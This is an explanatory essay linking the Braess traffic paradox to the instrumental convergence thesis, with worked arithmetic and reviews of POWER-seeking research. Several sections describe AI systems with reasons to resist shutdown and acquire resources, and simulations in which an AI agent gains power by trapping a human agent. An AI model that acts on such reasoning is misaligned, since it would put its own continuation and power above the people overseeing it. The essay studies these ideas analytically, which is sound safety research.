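# Why collective losses from added options leave individual power-seeking incentives intact

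## The Braess paradox and the case that most goals call for power

The Braess paradox, a result from traffic planning, shows that opening a new road can lengthen every driver's journey, even when the road is free and nobody has to use it. Instrumental convergence is the thesis, from writing about advanced artificial intelligence, that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival, because those means help with nearly any goal. Few authors have compared the two, but both concern what an agent gains by having more options, and at first they seem to have opposite implications.

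### Eighteen drivers and a bridge

The mathematician Dietrich Braess published the paradox in German in 1968, in a paper on predicting traffic flow through a road network. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is an English version of that paper. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing Games* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) uses a network with rounder numbers, and takes the costs and the number of players, 18, from an earlier laboratory experiment with human subjects.

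Eighteen drivers travel from the same origin to the same destination, and each wants to minimize the cost of their own trip. They can take an upper or a lower route, each made up of two links. One link is congestible and costs each driver 10 times the number of drivers on it. The other costs each driver 210 regardless of traffic. The congestible link comes first on the upper route and last on the lower route. A driver who shares a route with eight others has a cost of 90 on the congestible link and 210 on the other, for a total of 300.

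Suppose ten of the 18 drivers take the upper route and eight take the lower. Each of the ten pays 310. If one of them moved to the lower route, that driver would be the ninth there and would pay 300. Moving is therefore that driver's best response, meaning the choice that serves an agent best given what the others are doing. Once nine drivers are on each route, anyone who moved would become the tenth on the other route and pay 310, so staying put is the best response for all 18. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing alone. Every equilibrium of this kind costs each driver 300, regardless of which nine take which route.

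The authorities now open a free bridge from the end of the upper route's congestible link to the start of the lower route's congestible link. A driver can use both congestible links and avoid both flat charges of 210.

Compare the bridge with the upper route. Both begin on the same link. After that, the upper route costs a further 210, while the bridge leads to a link that costs 10 per driver. Since only 18 drivers exist, that link can never cost more than 180. The bridge therefore saves at least 30, and the same comparison holds against the lower route. An option that serves an agent better than its alternatives whatever the others do is a dominant option. (Goodyear and colleagues describe the bridge as only weakly dominant, a term that allows for ties, but with these costs there are none.)

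So all 18 drivers cross the bridge. Each congestible link now carries all of them, at a cost of 180 per driver. Each driver's total cost is therefore 360, a fifth more than without the bridge. This is again a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in which no driver randomizes between routes.

The extra 60 comes entirely from how the drivers' choices changed once the bridge was available. No road closed and no charge went up, and if the drivers all went back to the old routes, nine on each, each would pay 300 again. Goodyear and colleagues compare this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

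Whether the bridge does harm depends on how many other people have the same option and use it. With ten drivers instead of 18, the same formulas give 260 each without the bridge and 200 each with it, so the bridge helps. With 14 drivers, both figures are 280.

Braess's own example has the same dependence on traffic. At six units of traffic, every trip takes 83 units of time without the extra link and 92 with it. At two units of traffic, everyone uses the link, and the formulas imply that it shortens the trip. At 20, nobody uses it. Braess described a "critical flow", in which every route that carries traffic takes the same time and no empty route is faster. When the crowd is so large that one car makes no difference, this is much the same as a Nash equilibrium, though Braess did not use that term and distinguished his approach from game theory.

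The new link is a dominant option in the 18-driver network but not in the 1968 example. With six units of traffic in the 1968 example, only a third of the cars take the path through the new link, and the rest stay on the old routes. If all of them took the new path, the trip would take 136 by Braess's formulas, and a driver who went back to an old route would need only 110. The 18-driver case is useful because dominance makes each driver's incentive as clear as possible.

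Braess later wrote, in a short note titled *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, that his result is merely counterintuitive rather than a true paradox, and that it arises because an equilibrium differs from an optimum. Traffic reaches an equilibrium when each person looks after their own trip, while the optimum is the pattern a planner would choose for all of them. A better network would bring better trips, as people tend to assume, if traffic always settled at the optimum.

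*Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants* (Das Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a group can lose from an added path even when its members share a goal rather than acting selfishly. In the experiment, sixteen colonies of the ant *Diacamma indicum* moved nest across a small network, eight with a removable bridge in place and eight without it. The colonies with the bridge took longer per ant. The ants that lead their nestmates to the new nest mostly chose the shortest path, which was also the narrowest, and got in one another's way. Ants in a colony have every reason to want the whole move to go quickly, so a conflict of aims can hardly be the cause. In the paper's model, the slowdown comes from habit, because leaders tend to reuse a path they have found and wandering ants find the shortest path most often. The result provides little evidence about incentives,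 since the ants in that model don't work out their best responses.

### Why most goals seem to call for power

The idea of instrumental convergence starts from a worry about machines whose goals look harmless. Omohundro (2007; in conference proceedings, 2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

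Omohundro's example, in a talk on the paper that he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose goal is to play chess. The goal doesn't mention staying alive, but the robot can't play chess if it is switched off. Being switched off is therefore a very bad outcome by the robot's own standard, and it has a reason to prevent it. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them could help it pursue chess more effectively. Almost any other goal would give it the same reasons, which is why Omohundro expected these drives to be so widespread.

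The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name and its usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that certain things would make an agent more likely to succeed, whichever of many different final goals it had and in many different situations. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake; an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Bostrom inferred that because these means are so widely useful, they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

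This is a claim about tendencies, and it has two steps. First, certain means help with most goals. Second, agents will therefore pursue those means, which requires them to notice that the means are useful. Bostrom thought more intelligent agents were more likely to notice. They don't need to feel an urge to pursue the means. He disliked the word "drive" for that reason, and pointed out that people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return without feeling any drive to do so.

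Bostrom lists five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Survival helps because an agent that still exists later can usually do something for its goal then, even if it places no value on its own existence. Resources help because an agent with mature technology could use time, space, matter and energy to pursue almost any goal.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it is useful for so many purposes, and keeping one's options open gives power for the same reason. A person under physical restraint has little power because restraint gets in the way of most goals. Survival also fits the definition, since an agent that has been destroyed has only one possible future, whatever it wanted.

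Suppose one door leads to a single room and another to a corridor with ten rooms. Agents with different goals will want different rooms. A few will want the room behind the first door, but most will want one off the corridor. Someone who knew nothing about an agent's goal should therefore bet that it will choose the corridor. Turner and colleagues formalized this reasoning for a single agent in a fixed environment. They proved that when the environment has certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Many environments in which the agent can be shut down have these symmetries.

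Power here is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, whatever its goal turns out to be. An agent can seek power in this sense without wanting to dominate anyone, for example by saving money or keeping a relationship intact.

### A bridge that suits every errand

Suppose the 18 drivers have different goals. One is a surgeon on the way to an operation, another is delivering flowers, and a third wants a longer afternoon at the beach. The travel times in the network don't depend on these goals. Saved time, like money, is useful for almost any goal, so nearly all drivers have reason to want a faster trip. When the bridge is open, the route across it is always the fastest.

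A planner who knew nothing about anybody's errand could therefore predict where all 18 would drive. Bostrom had this sort of prediction in mind when he wrote that convergent reasons let us infer something about an agent's intermediate objectives without detailed knowledge of its final goals. There are exceptions on the road, as he allowed there would be elsewhere: a driver who is out for the scenery may not care about time. But the mapping is close. (It is an inference from the two literatures, and not a claim that Braess or Bostrom made.)

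The prediction is that once the bridge opens, each driver has three routes instead of two but spends 60 more on the trip, leaving that much less for the operation, the flowers or the beach. If power means what a driver can go on to achieve, every driver has lost some, even though counting routes would show a gain.

An extra route can never leave a driver who is alone on the road worse off, because the driver can ignore it. On this network, the bridge lowers the total for a lone driver's trip from 220 to 20. Gu and Zhang (2026) note in *On Information Controls* that, similarly, more information never lowers the best result open to a single decision-maker if it is free to acquire. That rule fails in games between several players, and they cite the Braess paradox as a typical example. Information and options differ, but more of either is safe for a lone agent because it can ignore what it has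 no use for and nobody else changes course in response.

Much of the classic case for instrumental convergence concerns agents in roughly that position. Bostrom's most dramatic conclusion, that a very wide range of goals would lead an agent to acquire resources without limit, is about a "singleton", an agent with no significant rivals. When an agent cannot rule out other powerful agents, he wrote, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways not yet fully understood, and these "may constitute important qualifications" to his examples. He gave the case of an agent that starts late and finds that its competitors have already secured all the resources within reach. That agent misses out because the opportunity is gone. The drivers' case is odder because they all have the opportunity and take it, yet all end up worse off than before it existed.

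If added options can hurt everyone who has them, do most agents still have reason to seek more? The case of the 18 drivers complicates both a yes and a no. Bostrom reasons that if a means is useful, agents will tend to pursue it. The bridge seems not to be useful, since every errand in town goes worse than it did before the bridge opened. Yet all 18 drivers take the bridge, as he would predict.

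## Why each agent gains from an option that costs the group

Whether the bridge helps a driver depends on the comparison. If the other 17 drivers keep their current routes, having the bridge available lowers the driver's cost. But every driver's cost is higher in the equilibrium reached after everyone has adjusted to the bridge than in the equilibrium before it was built. A driver controls only their own route, so they should choose it using the first comparison, which holds the other drivers' choices fixed. On this view, the paradox does not change the case for instrumental convergence, because that thesis concerns what each agent has reason to do.

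### Four prices for the same trip

Take a driver on the upper route when traffic is split nine and nine, and suppose this driver alone starts using the bridge. The upper route's congestible link still carries nine cars and costs 90. The lower route's congestible link now carries its own nine drivers and the newcomer, and costs 100. The trip comes to 190 instead of 300. (This figure and most of those below are fresh arithmetic from the network's cost formulas rather than published results.)

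Now suppose 17 drivers cross the bridge and one stays on the upper route. That driver's cost is 180 on the congestible link, which all 18 drivers share, plus a flat 210 on the rest of the route. The total is 390, but it would have been 360 if the driver had also crossed.

| What the other 17 drivers do | Cost on an old route | Cost over the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Split between the old routes | 300 | 190 |
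| All cross the bridge | 390 | 360 |

Each row compares the driver's options while everyone else's routes stay fixed, and in both rows the bridge is quicker. The paradox is the diagonal step from 300 to 360, where everyone else changes route along with the driver.

The rows illustrate a general rule. Write cost(S, x) for the lowest cost a driver can get from a set of routes S when the others do x. If a larger set T contains every route in S, then for any x:

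cost(T, x) ≤ cost(S, x)

The best route in S is also in T, so the driver can still take it. The rule requires x to be the same on both sides, but the paradox compares cost(S, x) with cost(T, y), where x is the old split and y is everybody on the bridge. The rule does not determine which of those is larger. Having the bridge available therefore never makes a driver worse off when the others' routes are held fixed, but opening it makes all 18 worse off because their routes change.

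On this network the inequality is always strict, because the bridge is a dominant option that saves its user at least 30. Goodyear and colleagues calculate what they call regret by holding the choices of a player's peers constant and working out what the player would have earned on each other route. When all 18 players use the bridge, each has zero regret, although each is 60 worse off than before it opened.

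The four costs in the table fall in the same order as the sentences in a prisoner's dilemma. *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023) uses a version in which a prisoner who betrays a silent partner goes free, two silent prisoners get one year each, two who betray each other get seven each, and one who stays silent while the other talks gets ten. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, point out that the prisoner's dilemma is a single game with an inefficient equilibrium, whereas the Braess result comes from a change in the network. The prisoners could betray each other from the start, but the drivers had no tempting option until the bridge opened.

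Not every Braess network gives so strong an incentive. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) describes the original 1968 example, in which the path through the new link would take 70 while empty, compared with 83 on the old paths. Drivers switch to the new path until it is no faster than the old ones. If there are so many drivers that one car makes no difference, a driver who then lost access to the link would have the same travel time, so the rule still holds, but as an equality. In a bigger network that Gisches and Rapoport studied, two free links raise the equilibrium cost from 190 to 240, and a driver who went back to an old route would have a cost of 250, only 10 more. So a Braess paradox guarantees that the option doesn't hurt the agent who has it if the others' choices stay fixed. In some cases, including the 18-driver network, the agent also gains by taking the option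 whatever the others do.

### A permit for one driver

Game theorists have found a similar puzzle about information, in which a player who learns more while everyone else's information stays the same can do worse in equilibrium. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that this result relies on comparing the equilibria of two different games. If one instead places both situations inside a single larger game of incomplete information, the player who alone learns more cannot end up worse off. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proved that having more information and having more strategies are formally equivalent, which suggests that Neyman's point extends to options.

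Suppose the authorities give one driver a permit to cross the bridge, and everybody knows it. The holder crosses, and the other 17 split between the old routes, with eight on the upper and nine on the lower. None of them can gain by switching. The holder pays 190. In this case, even comparing equilibria favors the driver with the extra option, because nobody else has it.

As the authorities issue more permits, holders pay more, and once more than 12 drivers have permits, each holder pays more than the original 300. Yet a driver without a permit would save at least 30 by getting one, however many have already been issued and even after the remaining drivers adjust. A driver who wishes that no permits had been issued can therefore still be right to apply for one.

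Basu and Weibull (2024), in *A knowledge curse*, found the same pattern in two-player games. In one example, both players have a dominant action that earns them 53 each. Then someone discovers a third action. Switching to it raises a player's payoff from 53 to 55 if the opponent keeps to the old action, and from 0 to 1 if the opponent has also switched. Both players therefore switch, and each ends up with 1, which is 52 less than before the discovery.

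In the main example, players gain no new action but learn which of two versions of a game they are in. Average earnings fall from 53 to 3 as this knowledge spreads, but at every stage informed players earn half a unit more than uninformed ones. If players who earn more also reproduce more, informed players replace uninformed ones and the population gets steadily poorer.

An agent has an incentive to take an option that harms the group only if the option is worth more to that agent than it costs to obtain. Basu and Weibull note that if the knowledge cost more to acquire than the half unit it brings, nobody would acquire it and everyone would keep earning 53. In the road example, a flat charge of more than 110 for crossing the bridge would keep all 18 drivers on the old routes, while a charge of less than 30 would deter nobody.

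### Where the loss comes from

A driver who moves to the bridge stays on one congestible link and joins the other. If k drivers are already on the second link, the newcomer swaps a charge of 210 for one of 10(k + 1), a gain of 200 − 10k. The charge for each of those k drivers rises by 10, so the move adds 10k to other drivers' charges, none of which the newcomer bears.

At the even split, k is nine. The first driver to cross gains 110 and the others together lose 90, so the bridge helps the group at first, lowering the total for all 18 drivers from 5,400 to 5,380. The total is lowest, at 5,360, with two, three or four drivers on the bridge, and returns to 5,400 with six. From the seventh driver onward, it is higher than before the bridge opened. In the table, drivers not on the bridge are assumed to divide evenly between the old routes.

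| Drivers on the bridge | Each bridge user pays | Each other driver pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 200 | 310 | 5,360 |
| 6 | 240 | 330 | 5,400 |
| 12 | 300 | 360 | 5,760 |
| 18 | 360 | – | 6,480 |

Until many drivers use the bridge, those who cross are better off than before it opened, and those who stay off it are worse off. When six drivers cross, each of them is 60 ahead and each of the other 12 is 30 behind. Everyone is worse off than at the start only when more than 12 cross, and even then a driver who stays off the bridge does worse than one who crosses.

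If the drivers switch one at a time, alternately from the upper and lower routes, their own moves save them 1,260 in total but cause other drivers to lose 2,340. The average driver therefore gains 70 by switching and loses 130 because others switch. The difference is the 60 by which every driver ends up worse off.

If one driver gives up the bridge when all 18 are using it, that driver pays 30 more, for a total of 390, while each of the other 17 pays 10 less. The group saves 140 overall, but a driver who cares only about their own cost has no reason to switch, because all the savings go to the others.

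A planner who could assign routes would send two to four cars across this bridge and keep the rest off it. In Braess's example, Nagurney and Nagurney write, the planner would leave the new link empty. They also describe tolls that would lead self-interested drivers to choose the planner's pattern. The toll on each link equals the extra delay that one more driver causes the others there. This is 30 on each of the two links most prone to congestion, 3 on each of the other two old links, and nothing on the new one. Travel time plus tolls then comes to 116 on an old path and 130 on the empty new path. Drivers are still as self-interested as before, but each now does better on an old path if the others keep their routes.

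Without tolls, people in laboratory experiments mostly act on that comparison. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, had groups of 18 paid volunteers repeatedly choose routes on this network, with and without the bridge. With experience, the players converged on the equilibrium routes even though their earnings fell sharply. Over 40 rounds with the bridge open, an average of 14.8 of the 18 players took it, according to the figures that Goodyear and colleagues reproduce.

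Gisches and Rapoport got a similar result with 180 students on their larger network. After each round, half the groups saw everyone's routes and costs, and the other half saw only the traffic and cost on their own route. Choices moved toward equilibrium in both conditions, so the extra information evidently didn't help the students avoid it.

### Each driver and all the drivers

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people who both act against their own interests do better than two who both follow them. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) considered whether this counts against the theory that each person has most reason to do what is best for themselves. He replied that the objection confuses what is better for the group with what is better for each member: "We do better, but each does worse." If both prisoners stay silent, each is better off than if both had confessed, but each would have done better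 still by confessing while the other stayed silent.

In Parfit's terms, self-interest is "collectively self-defeating" here but individually successful, and it was only ever a theory of individual success. He added that people choosing a code for everyone to follow would have self-interested reasons to vote against self-interest. Similarly, the 18 drivers could all sensibly vote to close the bridge and still drive across it while it remained open.

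Philosophers disagree about how far this defense extends. Fullhart reports that philosophers discussing the prisoner's dilemma mostly accept such self-defeat in a theory of self-interest, but that many in other areas of philosophy consider it reason enough to reject a theory. He thinks they are mistaken, since a self-defeating theory can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism. In his opening example, the would-be leader of a commune proposes a plan. When told that everyone would fare better under a rival plan, the leader cheerfully agrees, having said only that each member ought to follow the first one.

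Members of a group choosing how to live together have reason to be unimpressed by a leader who tells them only what each would gain separately. Instrumental convergence is less vulnerable to this objection than the leader's plan because it is a prediction. Similarly, predicting traffic requires knowing what each driver gains by each route, but not whether anyone should recommend the resulting pattern. The collective loss would count against the prediction only if it changed what the agents do.

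### What the argument takes for granted

If the drivers could make a binding agreement to stay off the bridge, each would do well to sign it, since 300 is better than 360. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) groups the Braess paradox with the prisoner's dilemma as cases where players could do better if they could persuade one another not to be selfish, or if someone forced them. The argument for the individual incentive assumes that neither persuasion nor force is possible. It also assumes a single trip, or at least that nobody's choice today affects how others drive tomorrow.

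The argument also requires that other agents don't treat a driver differently for having access to the bridge. This is a safe assumption on a road, because other drivers don't know or care who has a permit. It fails for an option, such as a weapon, that provokes a response when others see that an agent has it.

In Basu and Weibull's model, a small departure from random meeting can remove the incentive to become informed. They first assume that people meet at random, and then let informed people meet one another more often than chance would suggest. If this tendency is strong enough, the ignorant earn more than the informed, because they mostly meet each other and keep their high earnings. In the main example, the half-unit advantage of having the knowledge disappears once it makes a person more than about one percentage point likelier to face an informed opponent. When an option brings its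 holder a small gain and its spread does great damage, a weak link between having it and meeting others who have it is enough to reverse the incentive. The incentive to use the bridge is harder to reverse, because the bridge saves 30 to 110 on trips that total a few hundred.

Finally, each agent must care about its own results, though it need not be selfish. Parfit describes two parents who cannot communicate. Each can save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater one. Whatever the other parent does, each does best for their own child by saving that child, but if both do so, both children suffer the greater harm. Parfit observed that the problem comes from giving priority to someone, whether or not that someone is oneself. For example, a surgeon hurrying to a patient has as much reason to cross the bridge as a driver hurrying to the beach.

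A common aim would remove the incentive. A driver who counted everybody's costs equally would cross only if the gain, 200 − 10k, exceeded the harm, 10k. Starting from the even split, two such drivers would cross and a third would see no benefit. If all 18 were already on the bridge, any one of them would be glad to leave. Sharing an aim doesn't guarantee this result, as the ants showed. Their leaders choose paths independently, and Das Bairagya and colleagues note that the colony has no communication through which it could settle on one. But drivers who shared an aim and understood the network would have no reason to crowd the bridge. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about agents whose final goals differ, so the cases it was meant for usually lack a common aim.

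## Measuring an agent's power when other agents are choosing too

The 18 drivers all want a quick trip, but instrumental convergence concerns agents that might want almost anything, so a measure of their power has to cover many goals. Turner and colleagues defined such a measure, called POWER, for an agent acting alone. When other agents are present, how well one agent can do also depends on what the others choose. The main extension of POWER handles this by holding the others' strategies fixed, which is the comparison that makes the bridge look beneficial.

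### One agent and many goals

POWER is the best result an agent can expect, averaged over the goals it might have. For a single choice, the formula is:

POWER = E_{r∼D} [ max_a r(a) ]

Here r is a goal, written as a rule that scores each action. D is a probability distribution over goals, E takes the average over that distribution, and max_a picks the action a with the highest score. The agent learns its goal before choosing, which is why having many options is useful.

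In the earlier example of two doors, one leads to a single room and the other to a corridor with ten. If each room's score is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the average score is 1/2 for a single room, 2/3 for the better of two, and 10/11, or about 0.91, for the best of ten.

For an agent that acts over many steps, Turner and colleagues use a longer formula:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E_{R∼D} [ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

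The agent starts in state s. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and when it is close to 1, the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. V*_R is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s if its goal were R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

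With the same random scores, an agent that has been shut down for good still has a POWER of 1/2, because some goals happen to favor that state. If D contained only such goals, being shut down would give the agent the most POWER possible. Turner and colleagues therefore state their results for "most" distributions, which they define by taking any distribution and reshuffling which states get which rewards. If the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, the first state has more POWER than the second in at least as many of the reshuffled versions as it has less.

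An average over goals can also fail to reflect what most of them favor. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where a minority of goals with a lot to gain raises the average, even though seeking POWER is a detour for most goals.

They conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER takes power from others.

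### Holding the other players' strategies fixed

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, posting as midco and TurnTrout, treat an agent's situation in a one-off game as simply what the other players are doing. Turner recalled in a comment that he had first thought power among other agents might mean being able to enforce your will against their best efforts, but he decided this wasn't quite right.

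Their example is a team project in which each member has a different idea of a good result. You can get the best possible result by your own standard if your colleagues do whatever you ask, but very little if they sabotage you. Usually they pursue their own aims, which partly match yours, and your POWER is somewhere in between.

The formal setting is a Bayesian game, in which each player has a private "type" that determines what it wants:

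POWER(i, σ) = E_{t_i} [ max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, σ_{−i}) ]

The player is i, its type is t_i, and a_i is one of its available actions. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action, perhaps with some randomness, for each type a player might have. The symbol σ stands for everyone's strategies, and σ_{−i} for everyone's except player i's. The function f_i gives player i's expected reward from action a_i, averaged over the types the others may have and the actions they would then take. As before, the player picks the best action for each goal, and the formula averages over goals.

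Player i's own strategy does not appear on the right-hand side, so POWER depends on what the player could do against the others, regardless of how well it actually plays. The rule about added routes therefore also applies to POWER, and an extra action can never lower it as long as σ_{−i} stays the same.

### Games with a fixed total

Stavrianos and Turner proved one theorem about this measure. It concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same total, c, whatever happens. In such a game, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

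1. Take one player with one particular goal. Its best action earns at least as much as its actual strategy does, because an average cannot exceed the highest figure in it.
2. The same is true after averaging over the player's goals, so each player's POWER is at least the reward that player actually expects.
3. Add up these inequalities for all the players. Their expected rewards sum to c, since rewards sum to c in every outcome. Total POWER is therefore at least c.
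4. The gaps in step 2 are never negative, so they cannot cancel out. Total POWER equals c only if every gap is zero, meaning that each player already has a best response for every goal it might have. This is what a Nash equilibrium means in a Bayesian game.

Each gap is the amount a player could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs, which Goodyear and colleagues call regret. Total POWER is therefore c plus the sum of the players' regrets.

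A coin game illustrates the theorem. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins 1 if the sides match, the second wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing, so c is 1. Suppose both always show heads. The first player wins every round and has a POWER of 1. But the second could win every round by showing tails, so the second player's POWER is also 1, and the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can win more than half the time, and the total falls to 1.

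Stavrianos and Turner concluded that collective POWER tends to decrease as players' strategies improve, because each player has fewer mistakes by others to exploit. In a chess game between two beginners, either could win by playing perfectly against the other, but two perfect players have no mistakes to exploit. Stavrianos added in a comment that improving your own play leaves your POWER unchanged and lowers your opponents'.

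Total POWER shrinks when players become harder to exploit, which isn't always the same as earning more against their current opponent. Suppose the first player in the coin game chooses at random while the second always shows heads. The first has a POWER of 1 and the second 1/2, for a total of 1.5. If the first player notices the pattern and switches to always showing heads, that player's winnings double, but total POWER rises to 2 because the second player could now exploit the new habit. The theorem establishes the lowest possible total and where players reach it, but it doesn't establish that every improvement brings them closer.

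Readers disagreed about how much the result shows. Adam Shimi, commenting on Stavrianos and Turner's post, at first found it fairly obvious that better play leaves others less room. Turner replied that he initially hadn't believed the theorem because he had expected total POWER to be constant however people played. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total POWER is greater the worse everyone plays, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought the formal result was right and the intuition against it was wrong. Total POWER is greater when everyone plays badly because the sum counts opportunities that can't all be taken. For example, each of two beginners could win if the other kept playing badly, but they can't both win the same game.

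### What the bridge does to POWER

The theorem does not cover the 18 drivers, because their total cost varies with their routes. The definition does. Suppose a driver's reward is the cost of the trip with a minus sign, whatever the errand. (The application to the network, like the arithmetic in the coin game, is a new calculation.)

Each driver's POWER is then the negative of an earlier cost figure: −300 before the bridge opens, −190 when it has opened but nobody has moved, and −360 once all 18 cross. Opening the bridge raises each driver's POWER by 110, but it then falls by 170 when the others cross too. Even then, a driver who lost access to the bridge would drop further, to −390.

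In a constant-sum game, a new option could not lower everyone's POWER together the way it does in a Braess paradox. At equilibrium, the players' POWER adds up to c. If the new option leaves c unchanged, the total is still c in the new equilibrium, so one player can lose POWER only if another gains.

Stavrianos and Turner drew a broader principle, "power-scarcity", from their theorem. Under this principle, a player in a game with several agents tends to gain POWER at another's expense. When a reader asked whether this was true outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos answered that they conjectured it was but had proved only limiting cases. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), started from the idea that unaligned agents will eventually compete for power as they become more capable. The drivers compete for road space, but none of them gains the POWER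 that the others lose.

They also suspected that players with identical rewards would each have as much POWER as the game allows. But this also requires the players to coordinate. Suppose two friends both prefer one café to another but care most about meeting. If one goes to the worse café, the other can do no better than go there too, and so has less POWER than they could have had.

### A human who stops learning

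Edouard Harris and Simon Suo measured POWER in simulations of two agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The last of their three posts on this work is *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022).

Harris and Suo assumed that an AI would learn so much faster than a human that the human would seem to stand still. If both agents instead adapted to each other and played optimally, the result would be a Nash equilibrium. A game can have several equilibria, in which case POWER has no single value.

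Harris and Suo first trained the human agent to find the best policy for each of many randomly drawn goals while the AI agent moved at random, as though nobody had built the AI yet. They then froze those policies and trained the AI agent against them, again for many goals. Finally, they calculated each agent's expected future reward, averaged over the goals, from every combination of the two agents' positions. The AI agent's POWER is therefore still based on its best policies, but the human agent's is based on policies that it learned before the AI agent was trained and that no longer suit its situation.

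The first grid was three by three. The two agents could each occupy any of the nine cells, including the same one, which gave 81 joint states. An agent in the center can reach the other cells faster than one in a corner, so it has more options.

When both agents always had the same goal, they had the same POWER in every state. The human agent had the most POWER when both were in the center. It had slightly more POWER with the AI agent in the center and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), so the more capable AI agent's freedom of movement mattered more to the human agent's POWER than its own did.

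Harris and Suo then drew the two agents' goals independently of each other. The human agent now had the most POWER when it was in the center and the AI agent was in a corner. It had less POWER where the AI agent had more options. The AI agent's own POWER hardly depended on where the human agent was. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5, so states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. Harris and Suo called this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". When they made the goals partly alike, the correlation between the agents' POWER stayed negative until the correlation between the goals reached about 0.2.

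The agents could not block each other on this grid. They conflicted because each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions, with a separate random number for every combination. When the AI agent moved, the rewards changed in all the cells the human agent could reach. The experimenters had therefore built in a way for each agent to disturb the other. If the human agent's reward had depended only on its own position, the AI agent could not have affected the human agent's POWER.

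Harris and Suo ran a larger experiment in a maze with 31 open cells, where the agents had independent goals. They also tested a rule that forbade the agents to occupy the same cell, so that one could block the other. The effect depended on how far ahead the agents looked.

| Agents in the maze | Correlation of POWER, overlap allowed | Correlation of POWER, overlap forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
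| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Under the new rule, short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, because each blocked one of the other's moves. This gave them a shared reason to keep apart, so their interests were slightly less opposed. In one pair of states, the human agent's POWER before the rule was 0.680 with the AI agent beside it in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI agent farther away at a junction. Under the rule, the values were 0.640 and 0.651, so the human agent had more POWER when the AI agent was farther away.

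The rule took moves away from both agents, but when they were far-sighted it also gave the AI agent a new way to constrain the human agent. The AI agent had the most POWER when it was positioned to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and the human agent had little POWER in those states. The advantage of the blocking position appeared fairly abruptly, somewhere above a discount factor of 0.9.

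Harris and Suo described their results as anecdotal examples selected from hundreds of experiments, not a systematic investigation. For the Braess paradox, the more serious limit is that the AI agent adapts once and the human agent never responds. The experiments therefore could not show a loss like the drivers', which arises between equals who all adjust to one another. The correlations also compare positions within one environment, not how both agents fare before and after an option is added.

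### Later measures

Turner later added a warning to the copy of Stavrianos's post on his own website. He wrote that treating a reward function as an agent's goal misunderstands how AI training works, because reward signals shape a system during training and the system need not end up pursuing reward. The constant-sum proof still applies to whatever goals the players do pursue, but it can't be used to predict which goals training will produce.

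Some later work lets every agent adapt. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2023), consider teams in which one agent's failure or hostility could ruin everyone's results. They show that an equilibrium exists in which each agent best-responds to the others while balancing its task reward against the concentration of power. Their result does not establish whether a new option would leave the team better or worse off.

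Other researchers have kept people's behavior fixed. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant helping one user in randomly generated grids while a bystander pursued a separate goal nearby. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened over the next three steps, and compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

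The highest and lowest rates both came from assistants that could move any obstacle and freeze the bystander for three steps. The rate was 96% when the assistant inferred the user's goal and pursued it, and 27% when it tried to maximize the user's influence over future states. Yang and colleagues suggest that the first kind of assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the second had already allowed for them. This difference on the same layouts shows that an agent's objective can matter as much as its options. But the user and the bystander followed fixed planning rules, and Yang and colleagues say they did not do an equilibrium analysis.

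*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that an AI system should aim to increase human power, measured roughly by how many different goals a person could reliably reach. Heitzig and Potham work out how people will behave before working out what the AI system should do, in part because strategic equilibria may not be unique. Each person in their model has fixed beliefs about other people and prepares for the worst action that the AI system has not ruled out.

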